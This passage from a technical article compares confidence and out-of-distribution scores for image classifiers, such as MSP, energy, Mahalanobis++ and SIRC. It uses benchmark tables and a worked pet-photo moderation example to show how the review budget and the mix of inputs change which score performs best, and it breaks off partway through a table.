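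Two other methods change the features before computing a score such as energy. ReAct caps unusually large activations in the last feature layer, because OOD inputs tend to produce them. ASH removes activations below a threshold and rescales the rest.

### How well the scores separated bad inputs in 2022

Xia and Bouganis tested most of these scores on the ResNet-50 they used for the iNaturalist comparison. They measured how well each score separated correctly classified ID photos from misclassified ones, and from OOD photos in nine datasets. The table gives AUROC averaged over five training runs.

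| Score | Misclassified vs correct | OOD vs correct, average of nine sets |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Negative entropy | 90.1% | 91.8% |
| Maximum logit | 83.2% | 92.3% |
| Energy | 82.1% | 92.1% |
| ViM | 80.6% | 92.3% |
| GradNorm | 60.2% | 85.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 50.0% | 61.7% |
| Feature norm | 48.1% | 78.2% |
| Residual | 47.6% | 58.5% |

The first five scores differ by 1.3 points on OOD photos but by almost 10 points on misclassified ones. Feature norm, Residual and Mahalanobis distance do no better than chance at finding ID errors. The smaller differences also fit the scores' formulas. Entropy is 0.3 points worse than MSP on errors and 0.8 points better on OOD photos, and energy is slightly worse than maximum logit at finding errors.

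The OOD averages don't show the large differences between datasets. Near-ImageNet-200 contains ImageNet classes similar to the 200 training classes. Textures contains images of surfaces and patterns, Colonoscopy contains frames from medical videos, and Noise contains randomly generated pixels.

| Score | Near-ImageNet-200 | iNaturalist | Textures | Colonoscopy | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.6% | 94.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% | 89.3% |
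| Energy | 82.0% | 94.1% | 95.4% | 97.5% | 94.9% |
| ViM | 78.9% | 90.1% | 98.5% | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| Feature norm | 52.3% | 85.7% | 88.9% | 77.0% | 97.4% |
| Residual | 44.3% | 40.1% | 82.8% | 38.1% | 91.3% |

ViM was almost perfect on Noise but the worst of the top three scores on near-OOD photos. With the threshold set to accept 95% of correctly classified photos, ViM accepted 0.3% of the Noise images, while MSP accepted 57%. On Near-ImageNet-200, ViM accepted 80% and MSP accepted 60%. Random pixels apparently produce combinations of features that the training photos never do, while photos of objects similar to those in the training photos produce many of the same combinations.

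An AUROC below 50% means the score tends to rank the two groups in the wrong order. Colonoscopy frames had *less* of their features in unused directions than ordinary ImageNet photos did, so Residual scored them as especially familiar. Because ViM includes Residual, it accepted 45% of these frames at the same threshold, while energy alone accepted 14%.

The choice of datasets therefore affects which score appears best at finding OOD photos. Leaving out Noise reduces ViM's average lead over MSP from 1.3 points to 0.2 and puts energy ahead of both. A pet site that mostly receives photos of foxes and hamsters should give more weight to the near-OOD column than to the average.

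Some results also varied between training runs of the same network. Across the five runs, two standard deviations of MSP's AUROC was 0.3 points on misclassified photos but 5.7 points on Noise. Comparing scores on a single trained network could therefore mislead on the more unusual OOD sets, even with thousands of test images.

### Why feature distances depend on the network

Xia and Bouganis repeated the test with two other networks, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121, using nearly the same training settings. The results for MSP and energy changed by little more than a percentage point on both misclassified and OOD inputs. For Residual, the average OOD result was 41% on MobileNetV2, 58% on ResNet-50 and 69% on DenseNet-121. For Mahalanobis distance, it ranged from 44% to 73%.

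Both scores did much better on a larger network called BiT, whose developers had used different methods of rescaling activations when training it. Xia and Bouganis suggest that those methods may be the reason. Classification training tends to arrange a network's features so that the final layer can tell the classes apart, but many arrangements allow this, and only some suit a given distance measure.

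*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested scores on 44 public ImageNet networks. The table gives the FPR at 95% TPR, here the share of OOD images accepted, averaged over five OOD sets. It shows results for four of the networks and the average over all 44. The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, but one had contrastive training, which pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes. SwinV2-B and ViT-B are transformers, a newer type of network.

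| Score | All 44 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, contrastive | SwinV2-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.7% | 72.0% | 54.0% | 43.4% | 46.5% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 95.9% | 47.3% | 35.5% | 33.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 48.9% | 67.8% | 47.0% | 40.0% | 54.3% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 53.1% | 72.0% | 35.7% | 26.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 49.5% | 95.5% | 41.6% | 25.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 52.0% | 44.5% | 26.7% | 28.3% |

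Mahalanobis distance was the best score on the first ResNet-50 but did no better than rejecting images at random on the contrastive ResNet-50. Energy did no better than random rejection on the first ResNet-50. A result for one ResNet-50 may therefore not hold for another that was trained differently. Energy's performance also depends on training, as expected, because the loss doesn't fix the level of the energy score.

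Methods that modify activations, such as ASH, can fail even more severely. In Kim and Yoon's tests, one version of ASH was among the best methods on a ResNet-50, but its average AUROC fell to about 23% on two transformers, which means it usually scored OOD images as more likely to be in-distribution than ID images.

Müller and Hein attribute much of the trouble with Mahalanobis distance to variation in the length of the feature vectors. The method assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread. With many features, such a distribution would give vectors of nearly equal length within a class. In SwinV2-B, the lengths varied far more than that, both within and between classes. Images with short feature vectors got small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD, so the method failed to detect many OOD images.

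The same mechanism explains some failures on easy inputs. Single-colour images activate a network only weakly, so their feature vectors are short and Mahalanobis distance can accept them. Of 17 sets of simple synthetic images, Mahalanobis distance accepted at least 10% of the images in 10 sets when used with SwinV2-B and in 14 when used with another transformer.

Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before estimating the class averages and the covariance:

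$$\hat{h} = \frac{h}{\|h\|_2}$$

Scaling each feature vector to length 1 turns both (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) into (0.6, 0.8). With this scaling, the two transformers no longer failed on any of the 17 synthetic sets. On NINCO, a set of OOD images that its makers checked for ID content, the share of images accepted with SwinV2-B fell from 58% to 31%.

Normalisation can also make results worse, because it discards the information that the feature-norm score uses. This happened on three of the 44 networks, including the ViT-B in the table, whose feature lengths were already close to what the method assumes. These results cover only OOD detection, so they don't show whether normalisation makes Mahalanobis distance better at finding errors.

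Full normalisation isn't always best. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide each feature vector by its length raised to a power $\beta$, so $\beta = 0$ leaves the features unchanged and $\beta = 1$ gives Mahalanobis++. With $\beta = 0.5$, vectors of length 4 and 9 end up with lengths 2 and 3, which reduces the difference without removing it. The best $\beta$ varied widely between networks and OOD sets. On one CLIP network, full normalisation cut the share of OOD images accepted from 33.5% to 27.8%, but on one ViT it raised the share from 35.7% to 38.7%.

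Janiak and colleagues choose $\beta$ from two properties of the features, measured on ID data alone: the number of directions in which features vary within a small neighbourhood, and how quickly the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. Across networks, detection was generally better when the product of the two was lower. With $\beta$ chosen this way, the average share accepted over twelve networks was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for full normalisation and 37.2% for none. The average gain is small, and most of the variation between networks remains.

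A more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily provide better features for detection. Janiak and colleagues found that accuracy gaps of more than 10 points often came with no improvement in detection. In Müller and Hein's tests, SwinV2-B had 87.1% accuracy and the ViT-B had 84.5%, but without normalisation SwinV2-B accepted almost twice as many NINCO images.

### Tight clusters, rare classes and earlier layers

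The evidence is mixed on whether pulling each class into a tighter cluster makes OOD inputs easier to notice by leaving more empty space. *Don't Collapse Your Features*, published in May 2026, tested centre loss, an extra training penalty on the distance between an image's features and the centre of its class. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the average OOD AUROC was 93.7% with centre loss and 94.8% without it. The paper suggests that overly tight clusters leave less room between classes and make the covariance harder to estimate.

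The comparison includes only one training run without centre loss. Five runs with it ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points, so a gap of 1.2 points on the average could be largely due to chance. The gap on CIFAR-100 images is less likely to be due to chance, because it was also 1.2 points but the standard deviation was only 0.4. The final score also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because it came from a small network that combined Mahalanobis distance with two other measures. That network's training data included house numbers and random noise, two of the three kinds of OOD test image.

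Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. Neural collapse is the tendency of features from one class to shrink towards their average late in training. Across the layers of a VGG17 network, stronger collapse correlated with better OOD detection (0.77).

The two findings can both be true. Harun and colleagues used the energy score, which doesn't need a covariance estimate, and they compared layers of one network. Later layers are usually both more collapsed and better at telling classes apart, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of tightness. Janiak and colleagues also found that how well Mahalanobis distance worked depended on both cluster tightness and the number of directions in which features varied.

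The number of features relative to the number of classes may matter too. Under full neural collapse, the class averages are all equally far apart, which requires at least 999 features for 1,000 classes. The ViT-B that Kim and Yoon tested has only 768. Their variance term, which relies on these distances being roughly equal, added 1.2 points of AUROC on a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features but only 0.3 on the ViT-B.

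Class imbalance in the training data can also affect distances. *MM++* (Hossain, Islam Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) tested a ViT-B with ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have many images and others very few. On NINCO, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 40%, worse than chance, while Mahalanobis++ had 90%. A likely reason is that images from a rare class have few close neighbours. If a class has five training images, the tenth-nearest neighbour of a new image from that class must belong to a different class. Mahalanobis distance is less affected because all classes share one covariance estimate. On the pet site, a nearest-neighbour score could hold back too large a share of rabbit photos if most of the training photos were of cats and dogs.

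Most feature-distance scores use only the last layer before the logits, and that layer may have lost useful detail. Early layers respond more to texture and colour, and later ones to the kind of object. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) found that the best layer for Mahalanobis distance depends on the data. Layer weights tuned on OOD examples were higher for early layers with some changes in medical images, and higher for late layers with ImageNet. The weights could also differ between two near-OOD sets for the same classifier.

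Hossain and colleagues combine the last layer with one earlier layer. They choose the earlier layer by finding where the variety in the features drops most sharply on ID data, then compute a single distance over both sets of features. This can catch an image whose features look normal in each layer but don't usually occur together. With a ViT-B trained on ordinary ImageNet, the average AUROC was 92.2%, compared with 89.8% for Mahalanobis++. Nearly all the gain came from Textures and a few other datasets, and AUROC on iNaturalist fell from 98.8% to 98.4%.

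More features also make the covariance harder to estimate. In a test on corrupted ImageNet images, with ImageNet-LT as the ID data, adding the earlier layer raised the AUROC only from 74.9% to 76.1%. When Hossain and colleagues also used shrinkage, the AUROC rose to 84.4%. Shrinkage pulls the estimated variances towards their average, which keeps the directions with the least variance from dominating the distance. But the corrupted images still belong to known classes, so in joint rejection a score that flags them all could waste rejections on images the model classifies correctly.

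## How the budget and the mix of inputs change the order of scores

If the pet site knew $r$ and $g$ exactly, it could use the same order of photos for every budget. Real scores put some photos in the wrong place, and the errors fall in different parts of the ranking for different scores. One score might pick out the worst few hundred photos almost perfectly but rank the rest badly, while another is moderately good throughout. Which score is better then depends on how many photos the site can reject and on what people upload.

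### How two scores swap places

Suppose the site gets its usual 10,000 photos, of which 3,600 are bad, and 950 of the 2,000 OOD photos show cars. Score A is moderately good at finding every kind of bad photo. Throughout its first 3,000 rejections, 70% of the photos it rejects are bad. Score B is very good at finding cars and nothing else. Its 1,000 lowest-scoring photos are the 950 cars and 50 correctly classified pets, and it ranks the rest at random.

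| Photos rejected | Bad photos found by A | Bad photos found by B | Risk with A | Risk with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 36% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 950 | 32.2% | 29.4% |
| 2,000 | 1,400 | 1,244 | 27.5% | 29.4% |
| 3,000 | 2,100 | 1,539 | 21.4% | 29.4% |

Score B is better at a 10% budget, and score A is better at 30%. If bad photos make up a steady share of A's rejections, the two scores tie at about 1,600 rejections.

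With a budget of 1,000, the site rejects the 1,000 lowest-scoring photos. It accepts the other 9,000 whatever their order, so B's random ranking of them does no harm. With a budget of 3,000, the site has to choose another 2,000 from those 9,000, and B's ranking makes that choice random.

B's advantage also depends on the cars. If people stop uploading them, 9,050 photos remain, of which 2,650 are bad, so the risk is 29.3% before any rejections. B then gives its lowest scores to 50 correctly classified pets and ranks the rest at random, so the risk stays at about 29% at any budget. A is better at every budget as long as more than 29% of the photos it rejects are bad.

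One score is at least as good as another at every budget only if it finds at least as many bad photos no matter how many photos are rejected. If each score finds more bad photos than the other at some budget, their risk-coverage curves cross, and a single number can't show which score is better for every site.

### What an area under the curve hides

Most comparisons of scores nevertheless use a single number, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). It averages selective risk over every level of coverage, from accepting all inputs to accepting almost none. Papers often multiply AURC by 1,000, and the values below follow that convention.

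Suppose A also ranks photos at random after its first 3,000 rejections. Its AURC is then 239, compared with 298 for B. A looks clearly better by this measure, but B is the right choice for a site that can review 1,000 photos a day. About 150 of A's 239 points come from coverage below 70%, where the site would have to reject more than 3,000 photos a day.

AURC also gives very different weights to different mistakes. For $N$ inputs ranked from the highest score to the lowest,

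$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\text{bad inputs among the top } k}{k}$$

A bad photo at position $i$ counts in every term from $k = i$ onwards. Its total weight is $1/i + 1/(i+1) + \dots + 1/N$, which is roughly $\log(N/i)$. On the pet site, one bad photo at the top of the ranking adds as much to AURC as about 93 bad photos near position 9,000.

An alternative called AUGRC reduces this difference. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, credit it to Traub and colleagues (2024) and explain that it multiplies accuracy by coverage, which reduces the bias towards low coverage. Multiplying selective risk by coverage gives the share of all inputs that are both accepted and bad. The weight of a bad photo then falls in a straight line from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

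| Position of a bad photo among 10,000 | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC | Weight at a 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 9,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 9,500 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

A site with a 10% budget accepts the top 9,000 photos and rejects the rest. Each bad photo it accepts does the same harm, whatever its rank, and the rejected ones do none. Both areas give little weight to photos near position 9,000, where a small change in rank can decide whether this site accepts a photo.

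AUGRC doesn't show B's advantage either, since it is 129 for A and about 150 for B. Its weights fall linearly, so it depends only on the average position of the bad inputs. For a fixed classifier and set of inputs, it therefore ranks scores in the same order as the AUROC for separating correctly classified inputs from bad ones.

It makes sense to give more weight to errors near the top, because a bad photo that scores higher than nearly everything else gets through at almost any budget. An area is therefore a reasonable summary for a researcher who doesn't know what budget readers will have, but an operator with a known budget needs the risk at that budget.

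Rabanser and Papernot take the accuracy that a perfect ranking would give and subtract the accuracy that the score gives, separately at each level of coverage. At 90% coverage on the pet site, 71.1% of accepted photos would be classified correctly under a perfect ranking. A falls short of this by 3.3 percentage points and B by 0.6. At 70% coverage, A falls short by 12.9 points and B by 20.9. The average of this gap over all levels of coverage is called excess AURC. It equals AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking, so it puts scores in the same order as AURC for a given classifier and set of inputs.

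### MSP, energy and feature distances compared in 2026

In March 2026, Li and colleagues published a comparison of many scores on mixtures of ID and OOD images. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 (77.3% accuracy) and DeiT-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet (81.8% accuracy). The table gives AURC for eight of the scores. KL matching compares an image's class probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class.

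| Score | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 203 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Maximum logit | 204 | 346 | 303 | 157 |
| Energy | 206 | 346 | 356 | 214 |
| ReAct | 214 | 336 | 291 | 132 |
| Nearest neighbour | 221 | 347 | 261 | 103 |
| ViM | 271 | 359 | 300 | 140 |
| KL matching | 306 | 525 | 249 | 93 |
| Mahalanobis | 340 | 465 | 252 | 99 |

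These figures can be compared only within a column. Every accepted OOD image counts as an error, so a column with a larger OOD share has higher areas for all scores.

On CIFAR-100 with near-OOD images, MSP, maximum logit and energy differ by only 3 points, too little to choose between them. The order changes when only the OOD images are replaced with far-OOD ones. Energy is then 22 points better than MSP, and ReAct is better than energy.

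On ImageNet, MSP has the lowest area in the near-OOD column. In the far-OOD column, it is close behind KL matching and level with Mahalanobis distance, while energy's area is more than twice MSP's. KL matching and Mahalanobis distance are the two worst scores in the table on CIFAR-100 but among the best on ImageNet. The two tests differ in their classes, network and OOD images, so the table can't show which difference caused the change. Müller and Hein found that feature distances and energy both varied widely between networks trained on the same images, so the network is a plausible cause.

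How the scores were tuned may also have affected the results. Li and colleagues chose each score's settings to maximise its AUROC for OOD detection on validation images. Unlike MSP, which has no settings to tune, a score such as nearest-neighbour distance might have done better with settings chosen for joint rejection.

Their coverage counts only ID inputs, although their selective risk includes accepted OOD inputs. Scores with the same coverage can therefore need different amounts of review. Suppose scores C and D each reject 800 of the site's 8,000 pet photos:

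| Score | Misclassified pets rejected | Correctly classified pets rejected | OOD photos rejected | Total rejected | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 | 31.8% |
| D | 100 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 30.5% |

D has the lower risk at this ID coverage, but reviewers must check 600 more photos. If the site could reject only 1,200 photos and the same share of D's rejections were bad, D's risk would be 32.6%, higher than C's. An area based on ID coverage can therefore favour a good OOD detector more than a cap on all rejections would.

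Li and colleagues also report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of two shares. One is the share of accepted inputs that are classified correctly, and the other is the share of ID inputs that are accepted and classified correctly. For each confidence score, they found the threshold that gave the highest F1. On CIFAR-100 with far-OOD images, the best F1 was 57.0% for MSP and 57.4% for energy. On ImageNet with near-OOD images, it was 70.6% for MSP and 66.9% for energy.

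Unlike AURC, F1 describes a single threshold, but each score reaches its highest F1 at its own rejection rate. Li and colleagues report only areas under curves and F1 in this comparison, so their results don't show which score would be best for a site that can reject exactly 10% of its inputs.

The size of one score's lead over another can depend on which inputs were used to set the thresholds. In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Li and colleagues chose thresholds for MSP and ReAct on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images, then used them on a mixture of CIFAR-100 images and MNIST digits. The F1 was 24.4% with MSP and 24.9% with ReAct, a lead of 0.5 points for ReAct. The best possible thresholds for the MNIST mixture would have given 27.2% and 30.3%, a lead of 3.1 points.

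### When energy overtakes MSP

Xia and Bouganis had already shown in 2022 that the order of scores depends on the mix of inputs. They first varied the OOD share while penalizing all errors equally. They then kept the share at 50% and varied the penalty for accepting an OOD input relative to that for accepting a misclassified ID input. They used their ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-200 and averaged results over five training runs.

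When misclassified ID images accounted for most of the risk, MSP was the best score. The other scores improved relative to MSP as OOD images became more common or more heavily penalized, and some overtook it. The order also depended on how close the OOD images were to ImageNet. Xia and Bouganis grouped four sets as close, including Near-ImageNet-200 and iNaturalist, and four as far, including Textures and Noise. Energy and ViM were always worse than MSP on the close group but clearly better on the far group when the OOD share was high.

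They present these results as curves without a table, but their separate figures for misclassified and OOD images show roughly where the crossovers come from. Let $w$ be the share of bad images that are misclassified ID images. The AUROC for separating correctly classified images from all bad ones is then

$$w \times \text{AUROC for misclassified images} + (1-w) \times \text{AUROC for OOD images}$$

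Averaged over nine OOD sets, energy was 8.4 points worse than MSP on misclassified images and 1.1 points better on OOD images. The two scores therefore tie when about 11% of the images that should be rejected are misclassified ID images. Because this classifier misclassified 19% of ID images, the tie occurs when about 60% of all images are OOD.

The two scores tie at a much lower OOD share when the acceptance rate is high. With the threshold set to accept 95% of correctly classified images, energy accepted 69.8% of misclassified images, while MSP accepted 52.1%. Energy accepted fewer OOD images, 35.3% against 43.3% for MSP. At this threshold, the two scores accept the same total number of misclassified and OOD images when the OOD share is about 30%. The table gives the OOD share above which energy is better, with every OOD set in a group counted equally.

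| OOD images | By AUROC | When accepting 95% of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Four close sets | Never | Never |
| All nine sets | 60% | 30% |
| Four far sets | 31% | 14% |

Xia and Bouganis pooled the images from different sets, which gives larger sets more weight, so the crossovers in their curves may not match these figures.

When the OOD share is between 30% and 60%, which score is better depends on the threshold. At a share of 45%, MSP has a slightly higher AUROC, 90.9% against 90.2%. But when each score accepts 95% of correct answers, energy has the lower selective risk, 35.4% against 37.1%. Energy must do worse than MSP at some other thresholds, because its AUROC is lower overall. The order of the invented scores A and B also depended on the threshold, but the gaps between them were much larger.

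At the threshold in this comparison, energy rejects about 34% of all images and MSP about 33%. Both scores reject the same number of correct answers, so energy's extra rejections are all bad images. If MSP also rejected about 34%, it could at best match energy's risk. Energy is therefore at least as good at that budget, but this calculation doesn't show which score is better at 10%.

Giving OOD errors a higher penalty has much the same effect as having more of them. Suppose the penalty for accepting an OOD image is three times that for accepting a misclassified image. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers, energy then gives a lower total penalty whenever the OOD share is above about 12%, instead of 30% with equal penalties. Two papers could therefore recommend different scores for the same network and images because they use different penalties.

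The choice of average can also make scores look more or less similar. In their main results, Xia and Bouganis averaged risk over the share of correct answers accepted, because differences between scores were harder to see in AURC. When bad inputs are common, much of AURC comes from coverage levels where even a perfect ranking must accept some of them. For example, if 60% of inputs are OOD and the classifier gets 20% of ID inputs wrong, only 32% of all inputs are good, so any coverage above 32% includes bad inputs.

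### Why tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet disagree

In 2023, Narasimhan and colleagues also tested MSP, maximum logit and energy, using coverage of all inputs. In their main tests, half the inputs were OOD, and they weighted each accepted OOD input by 0.75 and each accepted misclassified ID input by 0.25. For CIFAR-100, they trained a ResNet-56 and used five OOD sets: house numbers, scenes from Places, two versions of the scene dataset LSUN, and Textures. They also repeated the test with other OOD shares and weights. The table gives the average area over the five sets.

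| OOD share | Cost weight for OOD | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 275 | 271 | 272 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 344 | 319 | 319 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 385 | 348 | 347 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 189 | 176 | 177 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 524 | 501 | 499 |

Risks can only be compared within a row, because their scale depends on the costs and the OOD share. With equal costs, energy and MSP are nearly tied, and MSP is slightly better on Places. At a cost weight of 0.75, energy is better than MSP on all five sets, and its lead grows at 0.9. Maximum logit and energy are almost the same throughout.

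Some of energy's advantage at a weight of 0.75 could be due to variation between training runs. The 95% confidence intervals for MSP and energy overlap on three of the five sets. MSP's area on one version of LSUN was 392 in one batch of experiments and 291 in another, although MSP doesn't use the extra training images that differed between the batches. That difference is more than three times the gap between MSP and energy on the same set. But energy had the lower area on all five sets in both batches.

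Energy mostly lost this advantage on ImageNet. With a pre-trained ResNet-101, half the inputs OOD and no OOD training data, MSP had a lower area than energy on seven of eight OOD sets, by 4 to 37 points. The exception was a set of colorectal tissue images, on which energy scored 204 and MSP 218. Maximum logit was closer to MSP than energy was. It was better than MSP on the colorectal images, slightly better on OpenImages-O and tied on iNaturalist.

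The kind of OOD image explains part of the disagreement. Narasimhan and colleagues also trained a classifier on only 40 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 60 as near-OOD inputs. MSP did slightly better than energy on these inputs, with an area of 262 against 266 (lower is better). Energy did better on house numbers and three sets of scenes, by 8 to 34 points. This agrees with Li and colleagues, who found that MSP matched energy on near-OOD images and did worse on far-OOD images when the classifier was trained on CIFAR-100.

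The order of scores may also depend on the classifier. For most of their CIFAR-100 tests, Narasimhan and colleagues trained on only half of the usual training images and kept the other half for methods that need extra unlabelled data. In a related set of runs, MSP's AUROC for OOD detection ranged from 49% to 63%, not far from the 50% expected by chance. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, it was close to 80% for CIFAR-100 classifiers. The tests used different networks and OOD sets, so the amount of training data may not be the only reason for the gap. Whatever the reason, when MSP is weak, another score has more room to improve OOD detection.

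Error weights alone can't explain why MSP usually beat energy on ImageNet, because OOD errors had the same weight in both main tests. The number of classes and the network remain possible explanations. On ImageNet-200, with a pre-trained ResNet-50, energy had a lower area than MSP on eight of twelve OOD sets. MSP was better on Near-ImageNet-200, iNaturalist, a set of food images and Noise, the last by only 2 points. But the 1,000-class test also used a different network and a partly different list of OOD sets, so these results can't separate the possible causes.

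In Xia and Bouganis's results for the same 200 classes, Energy clearly outperformed MSP on the Noise set, but MSP's results on that set varied widely between training runs.

Narasimhan and colleagues plot risk against the share of inputs rejected, but their tables for joint rejection report only areas under curves. The plots show one reason why results for small budgets may differ from averages over all budgets. The share of rejected inputs that are OOD starts high and falls as the OOD inputs run out. In a test with many easily detected OOD inputs, results at a small budget may therefore mostly reflect OOD detection, while results at a large budget also depend on how well the score separates misclassified ID inputs from correct ones.

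### When common measures give opposite orders

Two standard measures can rank scores in opposite orders on the same inputs. Franc and colleagues showed this in 2023 with one-dimensional synthetic data. The ID inputs came from three overlapping classes centred at $-1$, $1$ and $3$. The OOD inputs made up 25% of the total and came from a narrow bell curve also centred at $3$, so most of them fell where the classifier was fairly confident in the third class.

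The experiment compared scores based on the density ratio $g$ alone, the chance of error $r$ alone, and $r + 0.2g$. A higher score meant more reason to reject an input. The data were synthetic, so $r$ and $g$ could be calculated exactly.

They reported AUROC for OOD detection alongside OSCR, another common measure. OSCR is the area under the curve of accuracy on accepted ID inputs against the share of OOD inputs accepted. Higher is better for both.

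| Score | AUROC | OSCR |
|---|---|---|
| $g$ alone | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| $r + 0.2g$ | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| $r$ alone | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The density ratio is the best score by AUROC and the worst by OSCR, and the reverse is true of the chance of error. AUROC doesn't measure whether the classifier labels ID inputs correctly. OSCR, as Franc and colleagues define it, doesn't depend on how many ID inputs the system accepts, so a score can get a high OSCR by accepting only a few that are easy to classify.

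The mixed score was the best of these three for a system that must accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. It met both limits with the lowest error rate on accepted ID inputs, 14.3%, but came second on both AUROC and OSCR.

Li and colleagues cite two studies of real images, a benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues and a 2022 medical imaging study by Bernhardt and colleagues, as evidence that better OOD detection doesn't necessarily lead to better detection of a classifier's failures. Both studies support testing misclassified and OOD inputs together, but a joint test still has to specify a budget and a mix of inputs.

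Franc and colleagues also compared scores on real images. They set each score's threshold to accept 80% of ID inputs and measured the classifier's error rate on those accepted inputs. In the table, the OOD set is CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-10 for the MNIST classifier.

| Score | Error on accepted CIFAR-10 images | Error on accepted MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.68% | 0.01% |
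| Nearest neighbour | 0.67% | 0.04% |
| ReAct | 0.86% | 0.64% |
| Maximum logit | 0.98% | 0.14% |
| ViM | 1.23% | 0.19% |

MSP and nearest-neighbour distance were almost tied on CIFAR-10, and both did better than the other scores. ViM let through nearly twice as many errors as MSP, although the two had almost the same AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images as OOD.

These error rates leave out accepted OOD images, so they aren't the selective risk in joint rejection. Franc and colleagues limited the share of OOD images a score could accept, but they made the limit loose enough for every score to meet. On the CIFAR-10 test with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, it was 21%. If a fifth of all inputs were OOD, and a score accepted 21% of them and 80% of ID inputs, about 6% of accepted images would be OOD. The classifier got only about 1% of accepted ID images wrong. A difference of a few percentage points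 in OOD acceptance could therefore matter more than all the differences in the table.

The fixed rate of accepting 80% of ID inputs also doesn't fit the pet site's budget. The site would have to reject 1,600 of its 8,000 pet photos, plus any OOD photos, but its reviewers can check only 1,000 photos in total.

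## Combining a misclassification score with an OOD score

MSP is usually the best simple score for finding misclassified ID photos, but other scores catch some OOD photos that MSP misses. The pet site could compute a misclassification score and an OOD score for every photo, but it would then need a rule for turning the two numbers into one decision. Researchers have proposed four such rules. In the table, $g$ is the density ratio or an estimate of it.

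| Method | Accepts a photo when | Boundary of the accept region | Data it needs besides the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIRC (2022) | MSP passes a bar that rises if the second score is unusually low | S-shaped curve | Unlabelled ID inputs |
| Plug-in rule (2023) | A weighted sum of MSP and $-g$ is high enough | Straight line | ID inputs for the second score, and the ID share |
| POSCOD (2024) | A weighted sum of MSP and $-g$ is high enough | Straight line | ID inputs and unlabelled traffic that includes OOD inputs |
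| Two thresholds (2026) | Both scores pass their own threshold | Right-angled corner | Examples of ID errors and OOD inputs, to choose the pair |

### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC, short for Softmax Information Retaining Combination, to leave MSP's ranking almost unchanged for photos with ordinary features. With a second score $s$, it is

$$\text{SIRC} = -(1-\text{MSP})\left(1+e^{-b(s-a)}\right)$$

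They use the feature norm or Residual for $s$. They set $a$ to three standard deviations below the mean of $s$ on ID data and $b$ to one divided by the standard deviation, so neither requires OOD data.

Suppose the feature norms of pet photos average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, so that $a = 70$ and $b = 0.1$. At a norm of 100, the second bracket is 1.05, and SIRC ranks photos in nearly the same order as MSP. The bracket grows to 2 at a norm of 70, 3.7 at 60 and 21 at 40. If the site accepts photos with a SIRC score of at least −0.3, a photo with a norm of 100 needs an MSP of at least 0.71, rising to 0.85 at a norm of 70, 0.92 at 60 and 0.99 at 40.

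SIRC worked as intended on the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-200. The table gives the shares of misclassified and OOD photos accepted when each threshold is set to accept 95% of correctly classified photos. All results are averaged over five training runs, and the OOD column is also averaged over nine OOD sets.

| Score | Misclassified ID accepted | OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% |
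| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| SIRC, MSP with feature norm | 52.7% | 40.3% |
| SIRC, MSP with Residual | 52.1% | 35.0% |
| SIRC, negative entropy with Residual | 54.0% | 30.1% |

SIRC with MSP and Residual accepted about as few OOD photos as energy did, and found as many ID errors as MSP. But much of the improvement came from two of the nine sets. Acceptance fell from 57% to 11% on Noise and from 37% to 20% on Textures. Over the other seven sets it fell only from 42.3% to 40.6%, and on Near-ImageNet-200 it didn't fall.

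### Three photos under SIRC and a linear rule

When 20% of photos are OOD and the cutoff is 0.5, the best possible rule under a cap on all rejections ranks photos by $r + 0.125g$, reversed here so that higher means accept. The table compares this rule with SIRC on three invented photos, with $r$ = 1 − MSP and the same feature-norm settings as before.

| Photo | MSP | Feature norm | $g$ | SIRC | Linear rule | Chance of being bad |
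|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.95 | 100 | 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.07 |
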